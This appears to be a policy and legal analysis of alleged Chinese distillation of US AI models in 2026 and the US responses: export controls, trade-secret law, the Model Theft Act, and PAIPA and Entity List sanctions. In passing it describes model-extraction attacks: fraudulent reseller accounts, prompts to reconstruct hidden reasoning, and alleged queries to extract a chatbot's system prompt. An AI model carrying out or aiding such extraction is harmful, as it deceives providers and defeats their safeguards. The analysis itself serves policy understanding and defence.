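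A developer can also have the stronger model score the student model's attempts, then use those scores to train the student through reinforcement learning. This way, the student isn't limited to imitating the stronger model's wording.

### The disclosures of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

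| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities sought | How Anthropic traced the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning; marking other models' answers; harmless replies to politically sensitive questions | Request data led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Using tools and computers; coding and data analysis; understanding images | Request data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
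| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and using tools in tasks with many steps | Request data and infrastructure; timing matched the company's public product plans |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' questions with those of unrelated customers. The totals work out to about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because hundreds of accounts sent nearly identical requests about the same narrow abilities. It also compared internet addresses and, in some cases, received confirmation from other companies that had seen the same users.

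The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for accounts that hid their owner to switch so quickly.

OpenAI told the House of Representatives' committee on China in a letter that it had seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier ..." (quoted in Defense One, 2026). According to OpenAI, DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect answers automatically and disguised their access by going through third parties (Just Security, *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*).

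Google reported a campaign of about 100,000 queries to its Gemini models (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). It did not name a company and attributed such attempts to private firms and researchers around the world, so its report is weaker evidence about China than the other two.

### How much the copying helped

None of these figures measures how much the Chinese models gained. Anthropic could count the questions, but it could not tell which answers a company kept, how it used them, or how good its model would have been without them. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide, because it matters how well the answers were chosen. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1 per cent, but DeepSeek's 150,000 were still 30 times as many as the Shanghai researchers used.

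In their September 2026 advisory, the three US security agencies made the much stronger claim that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the strategy of Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three companies Anthropic had named, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies also disputed DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost because it left out the cost of distilled data.

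The agencies' "billions of tokens" are a small fraction of the more than 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Five billion tokens of answers, for example, would be about one three-thousandth of that total. Distilled answers therefore can't replace the first stage of training, which still takes many chips. But they could supply much of the data for later training in reasoning and coding, where developers need far less data and good examples are expensive.

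An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered.

Better evidence comes from a delay at Z.AI after copying became harder. The company had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This suggests Z.AI depended to some extent on American models' answers. But the account comes from one unnamed person, and in the same week Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models about three times its size because of a new design.

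Distillation also seems to transfer some abilities better than others. In July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. The same week, British and American government testers found K3 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than other leading models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

### Whether an answer is controlled technology

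Most chatbot answers are not goods, software or technology that export controls cover. An answer explaining how to lay out a processor in the H100's class could be controlled technology, unless the information was already public. But distillers mainly want worked solutions to programming and reasoning problems. BIS could argue that these solutions are information for developing an AI model, but the control list no longer has an entry for AI models, so the solutions would be EAR99 at most. Exporters can usually send EAR99 items to China without a licence.

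BIS put Z.AI, then better known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, so an exporter needs a licence to send it even EAR99 software, which usually needs none. If an American model writes a program for Z.AI, providing that program is arguably such an export. But BIS has a good reason not to apply its rules this way, because the exporter would be the American company that Z.AI had deceived, and BIS could fine that company despite the deception.

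Access to the model is a service, at least as BIS has treated cloud computing so far. As an exception, Americans need a licence to knowingly support Chinese military-intelligence bodies, even if they provide only a service. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes more than 80 papers and patents in which Chinese military researchers used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A provider would break the rule only if it knew whom it was serving, and false accounts are meant to keep it from finding out.

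The barriers that Chinese distillers evade are therefore mostly the AI companies' own terms and regional blocks. The Remote Access Security Act might change this, if a model on an American server counts as an item under US jurisdiction. BIS could then require a licence for some foreign customers, and a distiller who used a false name to avoid the requirement would break export law. American providers would have to check their customers' identities much more carefully, including those who come through resellers.

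### Whether something sold to every customer can be secret

A model's ordinary answers are unlikely to qualify as trade secrets, because the provider gives them to anyone who pays, and OpenAI and Anthropic both assign their rights in the answers to the customer. A provider would have a stronger claim to what lies behind the answers, such as the model's abilities as a whole, its weights, or the reasoning it works through before it replies.

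Hidden reasoning is probably the strongest candidate for trade secret protection, because providers deliberately withhold it. Anthropic and the September advisory describe requests that ask a model to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. But the model writes a new explanation in response, which may differ from the hidden text. An owner would have to show that the distiller obtained the secret itself, not a useful imitation.

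*Compulife v. Newman* (11th Cir. 2020) is the leading case on taking a trade secret by collecting many pieces that are each public. Compulife keeps a database of life insurance premiums and lets anyone request individual quotes on a free website. A hacker working for its competitors used a program to request more than 43 million quotes, covering every combination of customer details in two postal areas. The trial judge thought that freely available quotes could not be a trade secret. The appeals court agreed that no single quote was a trade secret, but held that taking so many could amount to taking the database. The court reasoned that although Compulife had invited people to look up quotes, "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could".

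The trial court then ruled for Compulife. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the trade secret finding in 2024 but warned that automated collection of public data is often legitimate.

*Compulife* would help AI companies on quantity. Sixteen million exchanges are fairly close to 43 million quotes, and both sets of customers hid what they were doing. But the comparison is weaker in other ways. Compulife's quotes came straight out of an existing database, so enough of them reproduced part of it, while no number of answers reproduces a model's weights. Compulife also built its website for people, while AI companies sell access for programs that send thousands of requests, so a distiller can say it used the product as intended and paid for it. The ruling binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and most of the leading AI companies are in California.

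Owners have a stronger argument that the copying involved improper means. The federal definition of that term includes misrepresentation, and section 1832 punishes obtaining a secret "by fraud, artifice, or deception". A Chinese company that invents an American customer to get past a regional block is deceiving the provider. The owner's case is much harder if the customer uses its real name and only breaks a term against training competing models. That term restricts what customers may do with the answers but does not require them to keep anything secret. The distiller would also argue that studying a product through its answers is reverse engineering, which the statute allows.

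In *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, a suit filed in Massachusetts in February 2025, the owner based its claim on alleged deception. OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot for doctors, alleged that its Canadian competitor Pathway had used a doctor's identification number to get access. Pathway then allegedly wrote questions designed to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. A system prompt is a specific, hidden text, so it fits the definition of a trade secret better than a general ability to write code. The allegations show how an owner would frame such a claim, but not whether a court would accept it.

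A charge of economic espionage would be harder still. The agencies alleged only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which does not show that the companies meant to benefit the government. Military researchers who distilled a model for a defence project would be much easier to connect to the state.

Contract and computer-crime claims don't require a trade secret. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models, but a distiller that bought access from a reseller may never have agreed to those terms. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren* (2021) the Supreme Court held that people don't break it merely by misusing information they are entitled to access. The case is stronger against a distiller that used false identities or opened new accounts after a ban, and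 Just Security considers the statute perhaps a more direct fit than trade secret law. Defendants in China would be hard to reach under either kind of claim. American copyright law offers little help because it doesn't protect text that has no human author.

### From a White House memorandum to a threat of sanctions

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign organisations "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. The administration promised to share information about attackers with American companies, help those companies coordinate with each other, develop good defensive practice and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. Kratsios conceded that distilled models don't match the originals' full performance, according to the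 Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

*AI Distillation Attacks*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls the memorandum a meaningful first step but points out that it names no legal power the government would use. The memorandum also does not address the chips distillers need to train on the answers, or the chips they rent abroad.

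A day later the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. In July Commerce Department officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific.

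The accusation against Moonshot came that same month (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then wrote that when covert distillation amounts to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

The government had not carried out that threat by mid-October 2026, when *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that no company had been added to the Entity List over distillation. Z.AI was already on the list, but because of its military links. Earlier in the year, officials had considered adding DeepSeek over its support for China's military and intelligence services, but the White House held back to avoid raising tensions before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*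 (Collins, 2026).

The law does not seem to be the main obstacle to a listing. BIS needs only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company acts against American security or foreign policy interests. It doesn't have to prove that a model's answers are trade secrets or controlled technology. An article in Just Security argues that the evidence already meets the reasonable-cause standard.

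### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced a bill on 15 April 2026 that would make the government investigate distillation and publish the results. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) calls the conduct a "model extraction attack". The term covers unauthorised extraction of a closed model's abilities to build or improve another model, if the extractor does any one of three things:

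- gets around access controls, identity checks or regional blocks;
- uses false or unauthorised credentials;
- breaks terms that specifically forbid using the answers to build another model.

Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of questions, coordination between accounts, or timing that matches another model's development schedule. Anthropic relied on much the same signs. Training that complies with the owner's terms would not count.

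Under the bill as introduced, the government would have 180 days to determine which foreign organisations had carried out such attacks and which had sold access through fraudulent accounts. It would also have to identify any government bodies in China, Russia or other designated countries that had given material help. It would report to Congress 30 days later, provide updates for three years, and put the attackers' names on a public list.

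The committee of officials that decides on Entity List additions would then vote on whether to add the organisations and their majority-owned affiliates. The text requires that vote only for attacks identified after the first assessment, so a company that stopped in time could avoid the vote, though BIS could still list it under existing powers. The president could also block the property of any identified attacker but would not have to. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends that discretion, arguing that a president who can hold back sanctions has something to bargain with.

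The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April, after an amendment that gave most of the State Department's role to Commerce. IAPS noted that the bill still would not classify model extraction as trade secret theft, and proposed adding a provision that would. This would open the way to sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA). No court has yet decided whether model extraction is trade secret theft, and the provision would settle the question by statute, at least for sanctions.

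Just Security expected that Congress might attach the Model Theft Act to the annual defence bill. By October the House had passed its version of that bill and a Senate committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The Model Theft Act had apparently not become law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it. A narrower bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

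### Why competitors share so little information

A distiller that spreads its questions across Claude, GPT and Gemini may look like an ordinary customer to each provider. The providers could find it more easily by comparing suspicious accounts, payment details and internet addresses. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google exchange some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. But Bloomberg reported in April that they share little about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law lets competitors tell each other.

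An article in Just Security argues that narrow exchanges of security information would probably survive in court, but that cautious company lawyers will slow them down without official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued such guidance for cybersecurity in 2014, stating that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing legitimate cybersecurity information. Congress wrote a similar protection into law a year later. The Law Reform Institute, where the article's author works, has asked the two agencies for a new statement on distillation.

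The Model Theft Act would let companies report attacks to the Commerce Department in confidence but would not settle what they may tell each other. Some caution about such sharing is justified, because companies that exchanged prices, customer lists or release dates could use them to limit competition. A safe harbour would have to protect the sharing of security information, such as lists of fraudulent accounts, without also protecting those exchanges.

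### Objections and replies

Distillation is an ordinary research method that developers use to make smaller versions of their own models. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, which is highly critical of Chinese practice, accepts that distillation is good for competition. The White House says it objects only to large-scale, covert copying. The bill is broader, since breaking a provider's terms would be enough even without false accounts or large volumes. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, a Taiwanese news report, points out that terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often, so an AI company could widen the grounds for federal sanctions by rewriting its terms. The report recommends requiring both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. That would still cover the campaigns Anthropic described, but not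 a foreign student who trains a small model on a few thousand answers.

Critics also object that most of the evidence comes from the affected companies, which compete with the firms they accuse. The September advisory partly answers this objection, because three agencies signed it and listed the models each accused firm had targeted, but the agencies may have relied largely on the affected companies' records. The bill would produce regular public findings, but officials could not publish a company's confidential information without its permission, so an accused firm might be listed without seeing much of the evidence. A short public summary of the evidence for each name, which the Taiwanese report also suggests, would be a reasonable condition.

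China's embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reports, and later described the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory. The embassy's denial is hard to reconcile with papers in which Chinese researchers openly describe training on American models' answers. Those papers do not show that the researchers used false accounts or that the government organised the work.

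The cost of enforcement would fall heavily on cloud companies and resellers, which would have to find out whether a customer was acting for a listed firm. Blocking sanctions would also create problems for American businesses that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that private costs would be well below $214 million a year because the bill would affect very few organisations. Sanctions on a small laboratory would cost American companies little, but sanctions on Alibaba, one of the six firms the agencies named, could cost them much more because it has a large cloud business and customers around the world.

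A further objection is that American AI companies trained their own models on other people's work, and authors, artists and publishers are suing them for it. This has little bearing on whether opening false accounts is lawful, but it makes it awkward for a company to argue in one court that training on published text is fair and in another that training on its model's answers is theft.

Technical defences have so far achieved more than legal threats, if the account of Z.AI's delay is right. In October Anthropic stopped customers from editing the record of a conversation in ways that helped them extract its models' reasoning. The September advisory suggests that providers quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would receive worse answers and have no way of knowing.

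## Blacklists and sanctions that follow a theft

The US government has already blacklisted companies tied to stolen chip and data-centre secrets, but it has so far only threatened to do so over distillation. If officials conclude that a foreign company gained from a theft, they can, without waiting for a conviction, stop Americans from supplying it, lending to it or investing in it. BIS does this through the Entity List. The State Department and the Treasury can do it under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA), which makes trade secret theft a ground for sanctions.

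### How a company gets on and off the Entity List

A committee of officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides which companies to list. Any of these departments can propose a company, and the committee normally votes within 30 days. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires a majority vote to add a company and a unanimous vote to remove one. A department that loses a vote can appeal to two higher bodies and then to the president, so a single objection delays a removal but may not prevent it.

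To list a company, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk it will. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* gives examples that include supporting terrorism, supplying weapons and obstructing inspections. Trade secret theft is not among the examples, but the committee may act on other grounds. It can even list a company for something the company doesn't control, such as when its government keeps refusing to let American officials inspect it.

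Each entry on the Entity List specifies which items need a licence and how officials will treat applications, and BIS allows almost no licence exceptions for listed companies. But listing does not freeze a company's money, and Americans may still buy its products or shares.

To get off the list, a company writes to the committee's chair with its reasons. It has to show that it has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to resume it, or that it no longer poses a significant risk. The committee's decision is final, and the company cannot use BIS's ordinary appeal procedure. Some companies succeed, and BIS published a removal in November 2025.

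### Micron's secrets and Fujian Jinhua

The state-owned chipmaker Fujian Jinhua was building a $6 billion factory for DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Stacked DRAM chips also make up the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. The factory's technology was to come from United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese foundry that had until then made logic chips to other companies' designs.

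UMC hired three people from the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, the largest American memory maker, and put one of them, Stephen Chen, in charge of negotiating with Jinhua. The other two brought Micron's confidential files with them. When UMC's IT department found some of the files on an employee's computer, Chen approved two laptops disconnected from the company network so that staff could keep using the files unnoticed. One engineer used a stolen file to adjust UMC's design rules, which limit how small and close together a chip's features can be. UMC admitted all this in its plea agreement, according to the Justice Department's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case* (2020). Chen became Jinhua's president in the same month that Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices.

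Micron sued both companies in December 2017. A federal grand jury indicted them in September 2018, but the indictment stayed sealed until 1 November. BIS added Jinhua to the Entity List on 30 October, two days before the unsealing. The listing required a licence to supply Jinhua with any item subject to the EAR, and licence applications faced a presumption of denial.

BIS's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018) gives only the committee's finding that Jinhua posed a significant risk of becoming involved in activities that could harm national security, and does not mention Micron or any theft. The Commerce Department's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd (Jinhua)* (2018) gives a fuller reason, which is that Jinhua's new production, "in light of the likely U.S.-origin technology", threatened the survival of American companies that make memory chips for military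 systems. Lawder's *U.S. restricts exports to Chinese semiconductor firm Fujian Jinhua* (2018) connects the listing to Micron's allegations. The trade lawyer Douglas Jacobson, whom TechPowerUp quotes from Reuters, called the listing "a dramatic expansion of the use of the entity list for economic purposes".

Staff of the American toolmaker Applied Materials left Jinhua's factory the day the US announced the ban, and two other American suppliers, KLA-Tencor and Lam Research, recalled their engineers, according to people familiar with the matter (Caixin Global's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions*, 2018). Jinhua then had about 1,000 employees and a pilot line that produced 5,000 usable wafers a month. Within a few months, more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent there had returned to Taiwan, and Jinhua expected to stop production by March 2019 because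 it was running out of imported materials (Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*).

The courts took much longer. In October 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to one count of receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret. It paid a $60 million fine, accepted three years of probation and agreed to help prosecutors against Jinhua. In return, the Justice Department dropped the other charges, including conspiracy to commit economic espionage (UMC, 2020). UMC had good reason to settle because its shares trade in New York and it has many American customers. Chen and the two engineers never appeared in the American court.

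Micron and Jinhua dropped all claims against each other in December 2023. Seven months earlier, China had barred Micron's chips from critical infrastructure, and Micron had since promised to invest another 4.3 billion yuan (about $600 million) in its Chinese packaging plant. The settlement may therefore have had more to do with access to the Chinese market than with the strength of Micron's case.

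Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua in February 2024. She concluded that prosecutors had not proved that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data, but her written order did not explain why, according to *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*, a Bloomberg report carried by Air Freight News. UMC's plea established only its own conduct, so prosecutors still had to show that Jinhua, the customer, was part of the theft.

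### What the listing did that the trial did not

The listing stopped Jinhua's factory months before it would have reached full production and more than five years before the verdict. A conviction in 2024 could have brought a fine and the forfeiture of chips and income, but without the listing, Jinhua would by then have had years to sell memory made with the disputed process. If the aim was to keep Micron's technology out of mass production at Jinhua, the listing largely achieved it.

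Jinhua's listing did much less to hold back the Chinese memory industry. Another company, CXMT, began mass-producing DRAM in 2019 and became China's leading maker. Jinhua's building and equipment also remained. In August 2023 an association of chip companies warned that Huawei was assembling a network of secret factories that included Jinhua. If that is right, the listing may have pushed a company that wanted to sell ordinary memory towards one that the US government considers far more dangerous.

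The acquittal did not by itself take Jinhua off the list. The committee had never found that Jinhua stole anything, so the verdict did not contradict the listing. Jinhua could cite the verdict in a removal request, but the committee could decide that the factory still threatened American suppliers.

### The test in PAIPA

PAIPA, which became law on 5 January 2023, does require a theft. Under the U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), the president must identify each year any foreign person or organisation that:

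- knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of Americans' trade secrets;
- gave significant support to such a theft;
- belongs to, is controlled by or acts for someone in either of those groups; or
- is the chief executive or a board member of an organisation in either of those groups.

The theft must have happened on or after 5 January 2023. It must also have contributed materially to a significant threat to American security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, or be reasonably likely to lead to one. "Knowingly" covers people who should have known as well as those who did. The Act applies whether or not a foreign government was involved or stood to benefit.

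Once the president has identified an organisation, the Act requires at least five of twelve listed measures. They include freezing its property, adding it to the Entity List, restricting loans to it and barring it from government contracts. The president can waive the measures in the national interest but must explain the waiver to Congress within 15 days. The Act expires in January 2030.

The government did not impose any sanctions under PAIPA for three years. The first report was due in July 2023, but a month later Morgan Lewis' *An Initial Look at PAIPA’s Scope and Legal Risks* (2023) found no reported activity, and the president had not yet delegated the power to any department. The first sanctions came on 24 February 2026, when the State Department sanctioned a Russian broker called Operation Zero, its owner and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's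 *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, had sold the broker eight of his employer's hacking tools.

### The sanctions on Zhisuan and MiraclePlus

On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese organisations connected to Linwei Ding under PAIPA. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that the department sanctioned Zhisuan, Ding's start-up, for knowingly engaging in or benefiting from the theft. It sanctioned MiraclePlus, the Beijing investor and start-up programme, for supporting the theft by giving Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. The department also sanctioned two funds that MiraclePlus manages, and a company that one of the funds owns, because of those ties.

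The cut-off date excludes much of what Ding took. He had uploaded more than half of the alleged secrets by the end of July 2022. Only his uploads from 5 January to early May 2023 clearly fall under the Act. The State Department could perhaps also count the files he took that December.

Zhisuan's benefit is also less obvious than the announcement suggests, because prosecutors never showed that Ding used the files after uploading them. The State Department could answer that Zhisuan raised money by promising to replicate Google's infrastructure. The case against MiraclePlus is weaker still, because it provided money after most of the copying and Ding had allegedly deceived it with a fake reference. But the clause on support omits the word "knowingly", so the department may not have had to show that MiraclePlus knew about the theft. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google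 Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) points out that the sanctions do not mean MiraclePlus itself took anything from Google.

Ding is not on the sanctions list. PAIPA applies only to foreign persons, and his green card makes him a US person under the Act.

The government chose the same five measures as for Operation Zero, according to OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), the notice from the Treasury office that administers sanctions:

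- a freeze on property under American jurisdiction and a ban on transactions, except imports of goods;
- a ban on American bank loans of more than $10 million in any 12 months;
- a ban on foreign exchange transactions under American jurisdiction;
- a ban on bank transfers under American jurisdiction;
- a ban on significant American investment in the organisation's shares or debt.

The freeze already covers most of what the other four measures forbid, so they add little beyond meeting the legal minimum of five. The government could also have chosen to put Zhisuan on the Entity List, but OFAC's notice does not include that among the measures. A listing would have restricted foreign dealers who resell American goods to Zhisuan without using an American bank. It would have made little difference for the most powerful AI chips, which already need a licence for China.

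The freeze probably matters more to MiraclePlus than to Zhisuan, whose founder has been convicted and sentenced. The two sanctioned funds are yuan funds and may do little business with American banks, but MiraclePlus can no longer take money from American investors. A general licence gives its partners until 19 January 2027 to wind down their dealings with MiraclePlus, the three related organisations and certain companies they majority-own. The licence does not cover Zhisuan. Start-up investors usually hold minority stakes, so most of MiraclePlus's portfolio companies are probably not frozen.

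China's commerce ministry objected the next day, calling the sanctions "egregious" and promising unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry also said that China's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

### Why the acquittal did not prevent the sanctions

The sanctions came two months after Judge Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions. PAIPA, however, does not require an intent to benefit a foreign government, which prosecutors had failed to prove. The theft convictions still stood, and Chhabria's finding that Ding wanted to enrich himself and Zhisuan helps the State Department's case. ABC News reports that the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, but the sanctions do not depend on that appeal.

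The sanctions also do not legally depend on Ding's appeal against his theft convictions. Before the government had used PAIPA, Law360's *US intellectual property based sanctions could be imminent* asked how much proof the government would need and whether a court would first have to find a theft. The Act specifies neither. Both actions so far followed a criminal conviction, so the State Department did not have to prove a theft on its own.

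In court, Chhabria called the theft "feeble", while the State Department had to consider the same theft significant and a serious threat to the country. Both views can be defended because the Act also covers what may happen later, but nobody was required to reconcile them.

| Tool | Who decides | How strong the evidence must be | What they must find | Is a link to a foreign state required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
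| Criminal trial | A jury, or a judge if both sides agree | Beyond reasonable doubt | The defendant knowingly stole a trade secret | Only for economic espionage |
| Civil suit | A jury or judge | More likely than not | The defendant misappropriated a trade secret | No |
| Entity List | A committee of officials, by majority | Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts | The company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, or there is a significant risk that it will | No, and no theft is required |
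| PAIPA | The president, in practice through the State Department | The Act sets no standard | A significant theft since 5 January 2023 that threatens the country, and the company's part in it, support for it or tie to those involved | No |

If the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that a company stole a chip design, a criminal court should acquit the company, a civil court should find against it, and the Entity List committee could have listed it long before either trial. An acquittal therefore does not show that a listing was wrong, but it does mean that nobody has proved the accusation to the standard Americans expect before the state punishes someone.

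### Subsidiaries and the 50 percent rule

The Entity List names particular companies, and a subsidiary with its own legal identity is usually not covered unless BIS lists it too. BIS listed Inspur Group, a large Chinese server maker, in March 2023 but took two years to add six of its subsidiaries. A company can also set up a new subsidiary in a few days, much faster than a committee can vote to list it.

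In September 2025 BIS tried to solve this by extending the list's restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies own at least half. The rule adds their shares together, so if one listed company owns 30 per cent of a chip designer and another owns 25 per cent, the designer is restricted even if it is not on the list itself. The Treasury has long applied a similar rule to companies whose property it freezes.

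BIS suspended the rule for a year on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce between the United States and China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. The notice gives no reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the truce. At the same time, China extended by two months its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations, which it had put on its export control list in April 2025 (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)). The October sanctions on Zhisuan and MiraclePlus evidently did not disrupt this arrangement.

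As of December 2026, exporters may still sell to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company if no other rule forbids it. BIS can tell an exporter that a customer is a front and that sales to it need a licence, but it has to find the front first. The gap is smaller for advanced AI chips, because the chip rules depend on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. It matters more for components, spare parts and ordinary software that an unlisted Chinese company can buy freely.

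Even a restored 50 percent rule would not cover partners that a listed company does not own. Sophgo had no open connection to Huawei when it ordered the dies that reached the company, and Jinhua could be part of Huawei's network, as alleged, without any shareholding between them. Listed companies could also avoid the rule by selling part of a subsidiary to a friendly investor and keeping 49 percent.

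### Speed, reach and fairness

Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* (2026) notes that officials value these tools because lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the thieves or those who gain from the theft are abroad. A listing can work without a defendant appearing in court because it binds the suppliers and banks that do business with the listed company. Officials also don't have to present stolen files as evidence in open court, which protects intelligence sources and the owner's secrets.

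This speed puts companies at a disadvantage. Jinhua learned that it had been judged a risk from a single published finding, which did not include the supporting facts. BIS did not have to invite comments before the listing took effect. If all five departments vote, three can put a company on the list, and one can hold up its removal.

Courts offer listed companies little help. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. The Hong Kong clothing company Esquel sued after BIS listed one of its subsidiaries over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing because Esquel had not shown, as it had to, that BIS had clearly exceeded its powers.

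The Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, unlike the Entity List, is not exempt from ordinary court review. In January 2021 the department put the phone maker Xiaomi on that list, partly because its founder had received a state award and the company was investing in 5G and AI. Within two months a judge found the evidence inadequate and blocked the designation, and the department then withdrew it. Some Entity List entries might also be blocked if courts could examine them in the same way. PAIPA does not exclude ordinary review, so MiraclePlus could probably challenge the sanctions, though courts usually defer to the government on national security.

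BIS can reply that refusing a licence is not a punishment, since no foreign company has a right to American goods. This argument is persuasive when a military laboratory loses access to a few components, but much less so for Jinhua, which needed American machines to operate and lost a $6 billion project over a risk that BIS barely described. A low standard of proof makes sense for an emergency measure but is harder to defend for one that lasts indefinitely. BIS could still act almost as quickly if it listed a company first and then gave it an unclassified summary of the evidence, with a new vote after a fixed period or an acquittal. The committee already promises regular reviews of the list, but listed companies have no part in them.

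### Whether listed companies changed their conduct

There is little evidence that a listing has made a company stop stealing or using trade secrets. Jinhua stopped making DRAM because it ran out of equipment and materials, and it denied wrongdoing throughout. Huawei responded to its listing by building up Chinese suppliers and by getting the Taiwanese dies through another company. UMC cooperated, but BIS had not listed it. UMC was facing a criminal trial and stood to lose American customers and investors.

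The best example of a listing that changed a company's behaviour is that of ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. BIS listed it in 2016 for evading sanctions by sending American goods to Iran, rather than for theft. ZTE pleaded guilty and came off the list a year later. BIS then found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, and in April 2018 it barred American companies from supplying ZTE at all. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. To get the ban lifted, it paid $1 billion, replaced its board and accepted a compliance team that BIS chose.

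ZTE depended on American chips and knew exactly what it had to do to get them back, while Jinhua had no comparable offer. A company that expects a permanent presumption of denial has more reason to find other suppliers than to reform, and Chinese suppliers can now replace more of what it has lost.

The sanctions on MiraclePlus may influence investors more than thieves. An investor that could lose its access to dollars over one small stake has good reason to ask a founder who has just left Google where the technology came from. Some investors will ask, but others may avoid American money instead.

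## How Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands protect chip know-how

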